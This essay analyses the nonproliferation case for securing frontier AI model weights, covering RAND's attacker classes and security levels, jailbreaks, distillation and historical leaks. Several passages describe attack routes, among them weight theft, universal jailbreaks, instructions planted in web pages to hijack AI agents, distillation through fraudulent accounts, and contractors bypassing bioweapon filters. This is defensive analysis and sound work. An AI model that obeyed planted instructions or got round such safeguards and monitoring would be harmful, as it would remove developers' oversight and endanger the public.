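# Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities as a reason to secure frontier AI model weights

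## Model weights, their theft and the argument from nonproliferation

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The theft of most models would matter mainly to the owner, but the theft of a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability when it was made, may matter to everyone else as well. The argument from nonproliferation is that a stolen copy could give terrorists, criminals or reckless operators the means to cause mass harm, and that nobody could take the copy back. On this argument, how closely a developer guards a model should depend on what the model could help someone do.

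### What the file contains

A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots and AI agents, predicts how a text continues. Its architecture is a fixed structure that determines which calculations happen and in what order. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each intermediate result counts towards the next. Training begins with random weights. The computer runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the prediction with how the text really continued, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Later stages of training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or write working code, adjust the same numbers. Everything the finished model can do, from translating Portuguese to finding a flaw in a program, depends on the values its weights have reached.

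Training a frontier model costs far more than using one. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation in the United States, cited public figures that put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the computing for GPT-4 at thousands of GPU-years, where a GPU-year is one specialised processor running for a year. RAND estimated that using a finished model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thousand tokens is about 750 words. At that price, the sum reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are from 2024, and newer models have long since overtaken the ones they describe, but the structure of the costs is still the same, because the developer has to pay for training before the model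 can do anything useful, while whoever runs the finished model pays only for use.

Running a frontier model still takes more computing power than a laptop has, so a thief would have to own or rent larger hardware. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights fill terabytes, and a model of that size needs many processors working together. NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, notes that large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

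Using stolen weights is much easier than reproducing them. To reproduce the weights without copying them, an outsider would need the computing power, the training data and the developer's improvements to the training method. RAND counts only two prerequisites for using a copy: the computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which an attacker might be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about the theft of know-how, explains that a stolen training technique helps a thief build better models only if they also have the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weights file gives them a working model at once, which they can run or train further without doing any research.

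Weights are also easier to guard than the other ingredients, which is part of why RAND concentrated on them. An engineer can memorise an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it. Much training data comes from public sources. Terabytes of weights are harder to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file, so a developer can limit them to an interface that resists copying. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot just keep the file offline. Weights need protection during training, research and internal use, on the servers that answer customers, and sometimes on the premises of another organisation that runs the model for itself.

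RAND listed 38 possible routes to theft in nine categories, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed or planted employees, tampered equipment from suppliers and, at the extreme, armed break-in. The list also includes distillation, where someone trains a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities, without access to the weights themselves. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked.

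### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

Whether a system is secure depends on the attacker, since defenses that stop an amateur may not hinder a foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report therefore sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) to match each. The research team interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from frontier AI companies.

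| Attacker class | What one operation can draw on | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000, no existing access | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups on low-priority jobs | SL2 |
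| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with fewer means but real access | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, state resources such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
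| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that carry them out. A famous hacking group that launches a routine attack across the internet is mounting an OC2 operation, and a great power that treats a target as one among hundreds is mounting an OC4 operation. Terrorists and criminals figure most in the nonproliferation argument, and the thefts they carry out themselves mostly fall in OC3 or below.

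The experts scored how feasible each attack route would be for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic protections. RAND then placed each countermeasure in the security level matching the weakest class that could plausibly use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for states, so the defences against those eight appear only in the upper levels.

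The levels are cumulative and quickly become demanding. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, multifactor authentication and encrypted storage. At SL3, the developer lets fewer people access the weights, and only through restricted software. SL4 moves critical protections from software to hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network, except where the model is serving users, and calls for eight independent layers of security, up from four at SL4. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but is more cautious about SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

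The experts agreed closely about the bottom of the scale but much less about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 and SL5 are therefore better read as informed estimates of what would stop a state than as tested specifications.

The framework dates from 2024 but is still the common yardstick in late 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements for the highest level, with help from security engineers at the frontier laboratories, and adopts RAND's description of the strongest attacker almost unchanged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted all five attacker classes and built a parallel set of levels for know-how. The press uses the scale too. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews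 Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3.

The scale does not specify which level a given model needs. RAND said explicitly that the levels connect security measures to likely results, and that someone else has to decide what result is required. The nonproliferation argument is one way to make that decision.

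### The argument in five premises

Nonproliferation means preventing dangerous weapons or technology from spreading to more actors, as distinct from disarming those who already have them. The term comes from arms control, especially the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and nuclear powers agreed not to transfer them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) applies the idea to AI. It lists weight security as one way to limit proliferation, along with restricting the publication of high-risk models and giving access only to selected users. It also summarizes *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks and colleagues propose the same combination used in nuclear policy, with states deterring one another through threats of sabotage and nonproliferation measures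 aimed at rogue actors.

Applied to the weights of a frontier model, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever holds a copy of the weights escapes the developer's controls.
2. The developer cannot recall a copy, and the copy may spread.
3. Some capabilities become more dangerous with each added holder.
4. The capability in question is not already available elsewhere.
5. Security can stop the likely thieves at acceptable cost.

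Conclusion: the security around a model's weights should be as strong as the model's dangerous capabilities require.

The premise about controls rests on how people normally use a frontier model. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return the answers. The weights stay on those servers, so the developer can apply safeguards, which include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, monitoring use and closing accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor use or intervene. RAND judged that abuse "without restrictions or monitoring" is then "eminently feasible".

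The second premise combines two claims, that a stolen copy cannot be recalled and that copies spread, because each makes a theft worse in a different way. If the developer cannot recall a copy, a single theft does lasting damage that better security afterwards cannot repair. If copies also spread, someone other than the thief may eventually do the harm. An intelligence service might steal the weights for its own purposes and then lose control of them, or a criminal group might sell them. Barnett and colleagues say that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very challenging.

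The third premise applies only to dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities of a model that raise the risk of mass harm as more actors gain unrestricted use of them. Drafting good business letters is not one, since a thousand more people could have a tool for it without endangering the public. RAND names biotechnology and cybersecurity as the fields where governments have voiced concern about misuse. An ability that a handful of accountable organisations can hold safely may become dangerous when hundreds of unknown people hold it, because it is more likely that at least one of them wants to cause a catastrophe.

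Availability elsewhere matters because securing one source of a capability achieves little when another is freely available. Marginal risk is the risk that one more source adds to those that already exist. The scope of RAND's report reflects a simple case of this. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. The premise applies the same reasoning to rival models. An attacker has no need to steal a model if a different one with the same dangerous ability is free to download.

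The last premise concerns the remedy rather than the harm, and it depends on which class of attacker "the likely thieves" belong to. SL3 is enough if they are criminals, but only SL5 will do if they are the best-resourced states. Cost includes more than the security budget, because the upper levels restrict who may work on a model, how quickly they can work and what they can bring into the building. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

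The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold. If a thief gained nothing that a paying customer lacks, there would be no special reason to fear theft. If security could not stop the likely thieves, the danger might still be real, but the sensible response would be something else, perhaps not training the model at all. The level of protection the argument supports also depends on how dangerous the model is. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people needs very strong protection, while a model with no dangerous capability needs none for this reason, though its owner may have other reasons to secure it. Several AI companies have written policies that similarly require stronger security once a model reaches a stated level of capability.

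Two of those other reasons are common and should be distinguished from nonproliferation. A company that has spent a fortune on training does not want a competitor to get the model for free, and RAND observes that this commercial motive has always existed. Governments may want to preserve a national lead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo treats American models as strategic assets on which defence and the wider economy increasingly depend. Thiergart and colleagues say that a primary use of SL5 is to protect a laboratory close to automating AI research, which rival states would have strong incentives to steal from. All three arguments can justify the same security measures, but they are concerned with different losses. The company would lose revenue and the government would lose ground to a rival, so a copy held by a small extremist group with no product to sell and no army might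 matter little under either of those arguments. Under the nonproliferation argument, that copy could be the worst outcome, while the theft of a hugely profitable model that could help nobody cause mass harm would be an ordinary property crime.

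## What a thief gains that a customer does not

The first premise of the argument is that anyone with a copy of the weights escapes the developer's controls. That is clearly true of the controls on hosted models, but it matters only if those controls prevent some misuse. If a determined customer can already get a hosted model to help with a weapon, a thief gains very little for a lot of effort, and the developer would do better to spend its money on the controls than on guarding the weights.

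### What stays behind on the developer's servers

A developer that alone holds the weights can correct faults as they emerge and withdraw the model altogether, in addition to using refusal training, filters, monitoring and bans. Anthropic (2026) describes, on its safety policy web page, the layers of safeguards it planned for models that might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Access controls determine who gets the standard version and which vetted partners get a less restricted one. Classifiers, separate models trained to recognise dangerous text, score each request and each answer as the model writes it. Other classifiers check the traffic later, when a lightweight model scans broadly and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. When staff discover a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards, they can retrain the classifiers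 against it.

Of these controls, only the refusals are part of the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can remove them. The filters, logs and user accounts stay on the developer's servers. If the developer later corrects a fault or withdraws the model, the stolen copy is unaffected.

Developers now rely on these outer layers for their most worrying models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies relied on those safeguards when they released the models.

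*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, explains that two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have the same weights. The public can use Fable 5, which has blocking classifiers over more subjects, while Anthropic limits Mythos 5 to invited users because of its skill at cyberattack. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 rather than the more restricted product that customers get.

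The thief would also see more of the model's work. By default, Anthropic gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and on Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases much of the text the main model writes between the steps of a task. These measures are meant to hinder distillation, and they too run outside the weights. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, lists bioterrorism, weapons development and mass surveillance among the uses of a copy without safeguards, and adds that the thief could sell it to other states. However, the thief has to pay for computing and gets no improvements, so the copy slowly falls behind.

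### Four routes to unrestricted use

Theft is only one way to get a model without working safeguards. A developer may also publish the weights, a user may defeat the safeguards of a hosted model, or a rival may distil the model by training another on its outputs. These routes differ in how much of the original model's ability they deliver, how many people they reach, whether anyone notices, and what the developer can do afterwards.

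| Route | Share of the capability | Who gets it | What the developer can detect | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | All of it | The thief at first, others if copies spread | Perhaps the copying, but not the use | Nothing, once the file is out |
| Open release | All that the developer left in | Anyone with the hardware or a willing host | Not private use | Nothing |
| Defeated safeguards | Whatever the jailbreak unlocks | One person, or everyone who learns the method | Potentially every request and answer | It can fix the weakness and close accounts |
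| Distillation | Part of it | The distiller, then whoever the distiller supplies | Mass querying, but not use of the new model | It can close accounts, but the new model remains |

Stolen and published weights are technically the same kind of file, and someone who misuses either is equally hard to observe. Open release reaches far more people, which by itself would make it worse than theft. But before publishing, a developer can test the model for dangerous abilities, try to train them out, or decide to keep the model closed. Theft takes away that choice, and thieves have strong reason to target the models that a company decided to keep closed. When a model is published, everyone can find out that it is in circulation, and governments and security teams can study the same model that attackers have, whereas after an undetected theft only the thief knows there is a threat to prepare for.

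A jailbreak leaves the model under the developer's control. The user still sends each request to the developer, who may keep a record of it, and the jailbreak stops working once the developer finds and fixes the weakness. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works on most of the questions a filter should block and, until it is fixed, gives its user something close to the model without safeguards.

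Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its filters. An attacker might try to hijack an exempt customer's AI agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone would get serious help with a biological weapon this way. One of its reasons is that criminals already have a strong financial motive to hijack agents for free computing on ordinary jobs, which ought to be much easier, yet no large operation of that kind has come to light.

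### The case that theft is the lesser problem

The best argument against focusing on theft comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 it changed its safety policy so that ASL-3, its security standard for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the standard addresses a scenario in which large numbers of people have access to an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause that. Only a small number of employees could carry out a theft, so Anthropic judged that excluding them from the standard did not significantly affect the risk.

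The point about numbers of users is serious. Suppose 10,000 people learn a jailbreak and it works for ten days before the developer fixes it, giving 100,000 person-days of unguarded use. Fifty people sharing a stolen copy would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to reach the same total, and an equally capable model might be free to download long before then. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company worried about the rare malicious user among many would work on its filters first.

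The part about employees is weaker. Having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely, but a single thief could pass the file to any number of users. The change was also narrow, since Anthropic excluded only certain insiders and its standard still covers criminal groups, hacktivists and industrial spies.

Evidence since then suggests that guarded models often help people they should refuse. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests that would assist terrorism if answered. Each test was a single question, with no follow-up or jailbreak attempt. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused outright in 57% of cases, and in another 15% they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. They refused about 80% of requests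 about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. They complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful aim and 42% of those that mentioned research.

The headline figure is a limited guide to the best-guarded models. Of the 27 models tested, 23 were open-weight, and Anthropic's Claude was among the safest. The requests also covered terrorism in general, so the pilot is weak evidence about the specialised filters now used for biology on frontier models. Its one direct measurement of what a thief might gain comes from two public model versions from which third parties had already removed the safety training. These complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Ordinary safeguards therefore often fail, but they still stop more than half of what an unguarded model would answer.

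People also do serious harm through ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) collects cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, none of which required stealing a model. CyberScoop, a security industry news outlet, describes one in which criminals linked to the group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 cloud access tokens belonging to over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

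The filters can also fail without anyone attacking them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic conceded that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers it plans for, so a malicious person could probably have been hired.

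This one setting put an unfiltered model in front of 50,000 people, and it is hard to imagine a theft reaching that many in its first year. But because Anthropic still controlled the weights, it could turn the filters back on. It also still had the transcripts, so it ran another model over every message the contractors had sent. That model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and most of the rest from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that it has other, similar gaps that it doesn't know about.

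The same report covers a smaller incident in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key let them use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, so its monitoring had not worked well. It shut off the access within 90 minutes of the tip, which it could not have done if the contractors had stolen a copy of the weights.

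### Why theft can still matter more than its numbers suggest

Counting days of use is probably a poor measure of weapons risk, because it treats every day as equally dangerous. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks the contractor gap did little harm partly because meaningful help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. Anthropic is also moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models, since the requests in a weapons project may look harmless individually and alarming only as a series. If that is right, monitoring works best against the users who would gain most from a stolen copy. Someone with the weights can take as long as the project needs, whereas someone relying on a jailbreak has to hope for weeks that nobody notices the pattern and that the method keeps working.

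The blogger thezvi (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* that sustained use is probably more dangerous than a single exchange, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two specific problems that one conversation could solve. If so, brief lapses in a hosted model's safeguards are worse than Anthropic suggests, and a private copy offers less of an advantage. Which view is closer to the truth depends on what holds weapon-makers back, which is more a question of biology than of computer security.

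Theft also attracts different users. A jailbreak that circulates online draws mostly the curious and people who want the model to write something rude. People who would steal a frontier model, or pay a thief for one, have a purpose that justifies the trouble. For harms that require one capable and committed group, fifty such people may be worse than 10,000 casual users. Anthropic's current policy seems to account for this. For weapons of a known type, it covers individuals and small teams with basic training, and calls for precautions against opportunistic theft. For novel weapons, it covers well-funded teams with recent PhDs, and recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly RAND's fourth level. In both cases, it calls for developers to show that harm will not come through their products "or via theft of model weights".

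Closing the other routes also gives people more reason to steal the weights. Anthropic made this point in the appendix on weight security in its August 2026 risk report. According to the summary by ai.rud.is, stricter checks on customers, limits on arrangements under which Anthropic stores no data, and defences against distillation all make it harder to get a model's help without its safeguards, so theft becomes comparatively more attractive. Weak safeguards today are therefore a poor reason to neglect security, as the two have to improve together.

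Better filters push people towards stolen weights only if they could already mount a professional operation or buy from someone who did. Someone who relied on a free jailbreak last year can't respond to a better filter by breaking into a data centre. Even people with the means to get stolen weights will pick a downloadable model if one is good enough. There is no record yet of anyone turning to weight theft because the filters had become too strong, so the argument is a forecast based on incentives, though quite a plausible one.

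A thief gains the most over a customer when the developer never releases the model. In the same August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic uses it internally and has no plans to sell it. Outsiders can't jailbreak Model 2 because they can't reach it, and they can't distil it because they never see its answers. thezvi thinks it would be extremely bad if someone stole it. A thief would have full use of a model that customers can't use at all, so the premise about controls is strongest for models that a developer has withheld because they are dangerous.

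### Does a distilled model count as spread?

Distillation is a difficult case because it can transfer a capability to someone else while the weights stay secure. Anthropic's August report, as quoted by thezvi, uses the term "distillation attack" only for "unauthorized, systematic extraction" of a model's outputs to train another model, by people who get around controls such as regional restrictions. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in coding, cyberattack or biology capabilities.

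The campaigns that Anthropic has reported are far larger than that. It accuses seven laboratories based in China, among them Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of distilling its models since February 2026. According to CyberScoop, the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or around 850 a day for each account. Traffic on that scale leaves traces that Anthropic was able to measure, but closing the accounts does not recover the answers that the distiller has already collected.

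CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft, but that distillation bypasses those defences. Once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, it adds, others can distil from that developer's model. CNAS is mainly concerned with the American lead over China, but its point about onward copying applies equally to nonproliferation, since the original developer can't control the second model or see who learns from it.

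It is harder to establish which abilities the second model acquires. A distiller sees only the hosted model's answers, so a filter that blocks dangerous biology also keeps it out of the distiller's training data. The filter does not keep out general skill at reasoning and programming, which millions of harmless answers demonstrate. Anthropic tested its own defences by training models on real transcripts with and without them. As ai.rud.is reports, the defences clearly reduced what the new models gained in programming and cyberattack, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. A distilled model would not necessarily be as dangerous as the original, but thezvi takes from the report the concern that it might have some of the original's dangerous abilities and none of its safeguards.

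Current law is little help in deciding whether to call distillation theft. LawAI finds in a legal commentary that a trade-secret claim over distillation of the kind the laboratories describe would be very unlikely to succeed under current American law. Distillers often break the terms of service, but counting every such breach as theft would make the term too broad. Using false identities on a large scale is a firmer basis for a claim.

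For nonproliferation, what matters is whether someone new has a dangerous capability without effective controls on its use, not the legal label for how they got it. A company that distils Claude to improve its own programming assistant, and runs the result behind competent filters, adds one more holder of the capability, and probably one that could have developed it later by itself. But the company could also publish the weights. Moonshot did so with its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, although Anthropic's counts of exchanges do not measure how much any particular model gained from Claude. If a distilled model has a dangerous ability and its maker publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware to run it gains that ability. This would spread the ability more widely than most thefts would, and no security around the original weights would have prevented it.

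## Whether a theft is irreversible and how far stolen weights would spread

When people call the theft of a model irreversible, they may mean that nobody can get the copy back, that it will spread to other people, or that any resulting harm will be permanent. The evidence for these three claims is uneven. A developer almost certainly can't recall a stolen copy. Whether the copy spreads depends mostly on who took it and why, and whether the harm lasts depends on what the model can do. The first thief could use the model to do permanent damage without sharing it, and a copy could also circulate for years while doing little lasting damage.

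### Getting the copy back

The best evidence on whether leaked weights can be recalled comes from Meta's LLaMA language models. Meta announced them in February 2023 and let approved researchers download the weights. A week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, which has no central server to shut down because users download files from one another's computers. Meta asked the model-sharing site Hugging Face to remove the copies there, and later asked GitHub to remove a script that downloaded the weights. Both sites complied, but they couldn't remove copies on private machines, and people could still get LLaMA.

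Bengio and colleagues describe the same limit for models that developers deliberately release. Removing a model from the large hosting sites hinders many casual malicious users, but a motivated person can find a copy saved or reposted elsewhere. Takedowns therefore help least against terrorists and professional criminals, who are motivated almost by definition and matter most to the nonproliferation argument.

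LLaMA also spread quickly. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduces a post from the day after the leak in which a user reports running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly what a top gaming card has. Within about a week, a programmer had released free software for running the models on ordinary computers. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley warned Meta's chief executive in a letter that models like LLaMA, once public, "will always be available to bad actors" (US Senate, 2023).

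The senators could cite only slight misuse by then. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and researchers at Stanford had taken down a chatbot built from it because it gave false and troubling answers. The LLaMA case is good evidence that copies stay in circulation, but almost no evidence of how much harm they do. It is also an imperfect guide to the theft of a frontier model, because Meta had already sent the files to outsiders, the smaller versions ran on a single computer, and Meta made the next generation publicly available that July.

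RAND's second, arguable case of a leaked leading model occurred in January 2024, when an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French AI company, posted a compressed version of one of Mistral's models. In both cases, the leak came from people who had legitimate access to the files. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so any account of what thieves would do with a frontier model has to rely on comparisons with other stolen secrets.

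To undo a theft, police could seize the thief's computer before the thief copied the weights elsewhere, or the developer could pay to have them deleted, but neither would prove that no other copy existed. A more promising idea is to make the stolen copy useless. Barnett and colleagues list models that run only on particular hardware among the possible ways to limit proliferation, since stolen weights would be hard to run without that hardware. But they give the idea their lowest grade for technical readiness, which means that it lacks even a working prototype. For now, the claim that nobody can recall a stolen copy is about as well supported as any in the argument.

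### How long the harm lasts

Some harm from a stolen model could be repaired. A bank can refund fraud victims, and a company can restore its computers from backups. A software flaw that the model discovers becomes much less useful to attackers once people install the fix. But deaths are permanent, and if someone used the model to make a contagious pathogen, the disease could keep spreading even after every copy of the weights was gone.

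What people learn from a stolen model can also outlast their copy of it. A group that used the weights to solve the hardest step of a weapons project would keep the solution even if police later deleted the copy. A few weeks of undetected use might then matter more than whether the group could keep the weights for years.

### The value of being able to wait

Economists argue for taking extra care with irreversible decisions, even when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed this idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

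The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains quasi-option value with the example of a forest that its owner can either keep or clear for farming. The owner knows what the farmland would earn but not what the forest is worth, since it might contain valuable genetic material. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but an owner who keeps it for now can still clear it after learning more. The extra value this flexibility gives to waiting, which economists call quasi-option value, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the better immediate commitment.

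The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years if it is harmless, and a total loss of 60 if it is dangerous. The developer puts the chance of danger at 20%. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4, which is better than the 0 from never publishing. But if a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, the developer could give up the first year's benefits and then publish only if the model is harmless. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the quasi-option value is 8 − 4 = 4.

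If a thief publishes the weights in the first week, the expected value drops from 8 to 4, because nobody can act on the test results any more. The theft is a loss even though publication looked worthwhile on the information available that week. The economists' result therefore adds a reason to guard weights, since a developer can publish secure weights later but can't secure them again once they are public.

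But this result holds only under certain conditions. The OECD stresses that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved, so a company that secured its weights but never studied the model would get no such benefit. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whatever the owner decided. Testing inside a company fits that assumption reasonably well, but some dangers may appear only when large numbers of people use a model. Offering the model on the developer's own servers is a useful compromise, since the company can learn from real use and still withdraw it.

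The result is also harder to apply to security than to publication. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that the original proofs covered only choices that are all-or-nothing or have linear benefits. Publishing weights is all-or-nothing, but security comes in degrees, and its benefits probably aren't linear. Some earlier work concluded that the effect often fails in such cases, whereas Narain and colleagues argue that it holds widely and that the two real exceptions they examine are rather special. A developer therefore can't cite the 1974 result on its own as proof that it should buy more security.

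Security spending is partly irreversible too. If a developer builds an isolated data centre for a model that turns out to be harmless, it can't recover most of the money, which is a reason to wait before building. The OECD notes the same conflict in climate policy, where both the cost of acting and the warming may be irreversible. For weights, I think the deciding factor is how long the defences take to build.

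Bengio and colleagues judge that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years, so a developer that waits for proof of danger may have a dangerous model long before it can secure the weights.

The extra value of waiting may also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. The same is likely true of weights, so the size and likelihood of the harm a model could do should usually count for more than the extra value of keeping options open.

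### From the first thief to a dangerous user

A government that steals a frontier model has good reasons to keep its copy secret. The copy is worth more while rivals lack it, disclosure could reveal how the government's spies got in, and terrorists with the model might attack that government too. If the copy stays secret, only one more party has the model. That may be very bad for the country that lost its lead, but it doesn't put the model in the hands of terrorists or criminals.

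Governments do lose secrets they badly want to keep. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a hacking tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) relays a *Washington Post* report that NSA staff marvelled at the tool's power and the havoc it could cause if it leaked. Some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency kept the tool because it was so useful. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then obtained it.

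The NSA learned of the theft in time to warn Microsoft. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* recounts that Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, the Shadow Brokers published the stolen code, EternalBlue, a month later, and many machines still lacked the fix when attackers struck. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, locked the files on more than 200,000 computers that May and disrupted British hospitals. In June, less than eleven weeks after the code was published, Russian military hackers used it in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

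The Shadow Brokers also show that a state may have reasons to publish what it steals. Fortune (2017) described the group as widely believed to be a front for the Russian government. If that is right, one state stole another's weapon and published it, perhaps because embarrassing the NSA mattered more than keeping the tool. The group had first tried to sell its files, and it complained in a post that Fortune (2017) quoted that nobody had paid it to keep quiet.

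Stolen weights would probably spread more slowly than EternalBlue, because a frontier model needs expensive hardware, whereas EternalBlue was a small program that any attacker could run on an ordinary computer. But Axios' *NSA's rogue hacking tool sparks debate* (2019) notes that updating Windows is enough to stop EternalBlue's line of attack. No single update could protect the public against everything a stolen general-purpose model can do. Microsoft used a month's warning to protect many of its customers, but it is hard to say what a developer could do with a month's warning that someone was about to publish its weights.

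A state may also share a stolen secret deliberately, or fail to stop its people from selling it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them to build an enrichment programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. His network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran from the late 1980s, and later to North Korea and Libya. People still dispute how much Pakistan's leaders knew. The customers who most worried other governments had played no part in the original theft.

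Besides designs, Khan's buyers needed precisely made rotors, special metals and people who could keep thousands of fast-spinning machines from breaking. Libya bought large quantities of parts but never got a working enrichment plant. In October 2003, Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge components to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December. A buyer of stolen weights gets the finished product over the internet, so there is no cargo to intercept. But a stolen model loses its special value once an equally capable one is free to download, while centrifuge designs stay useful for decades.

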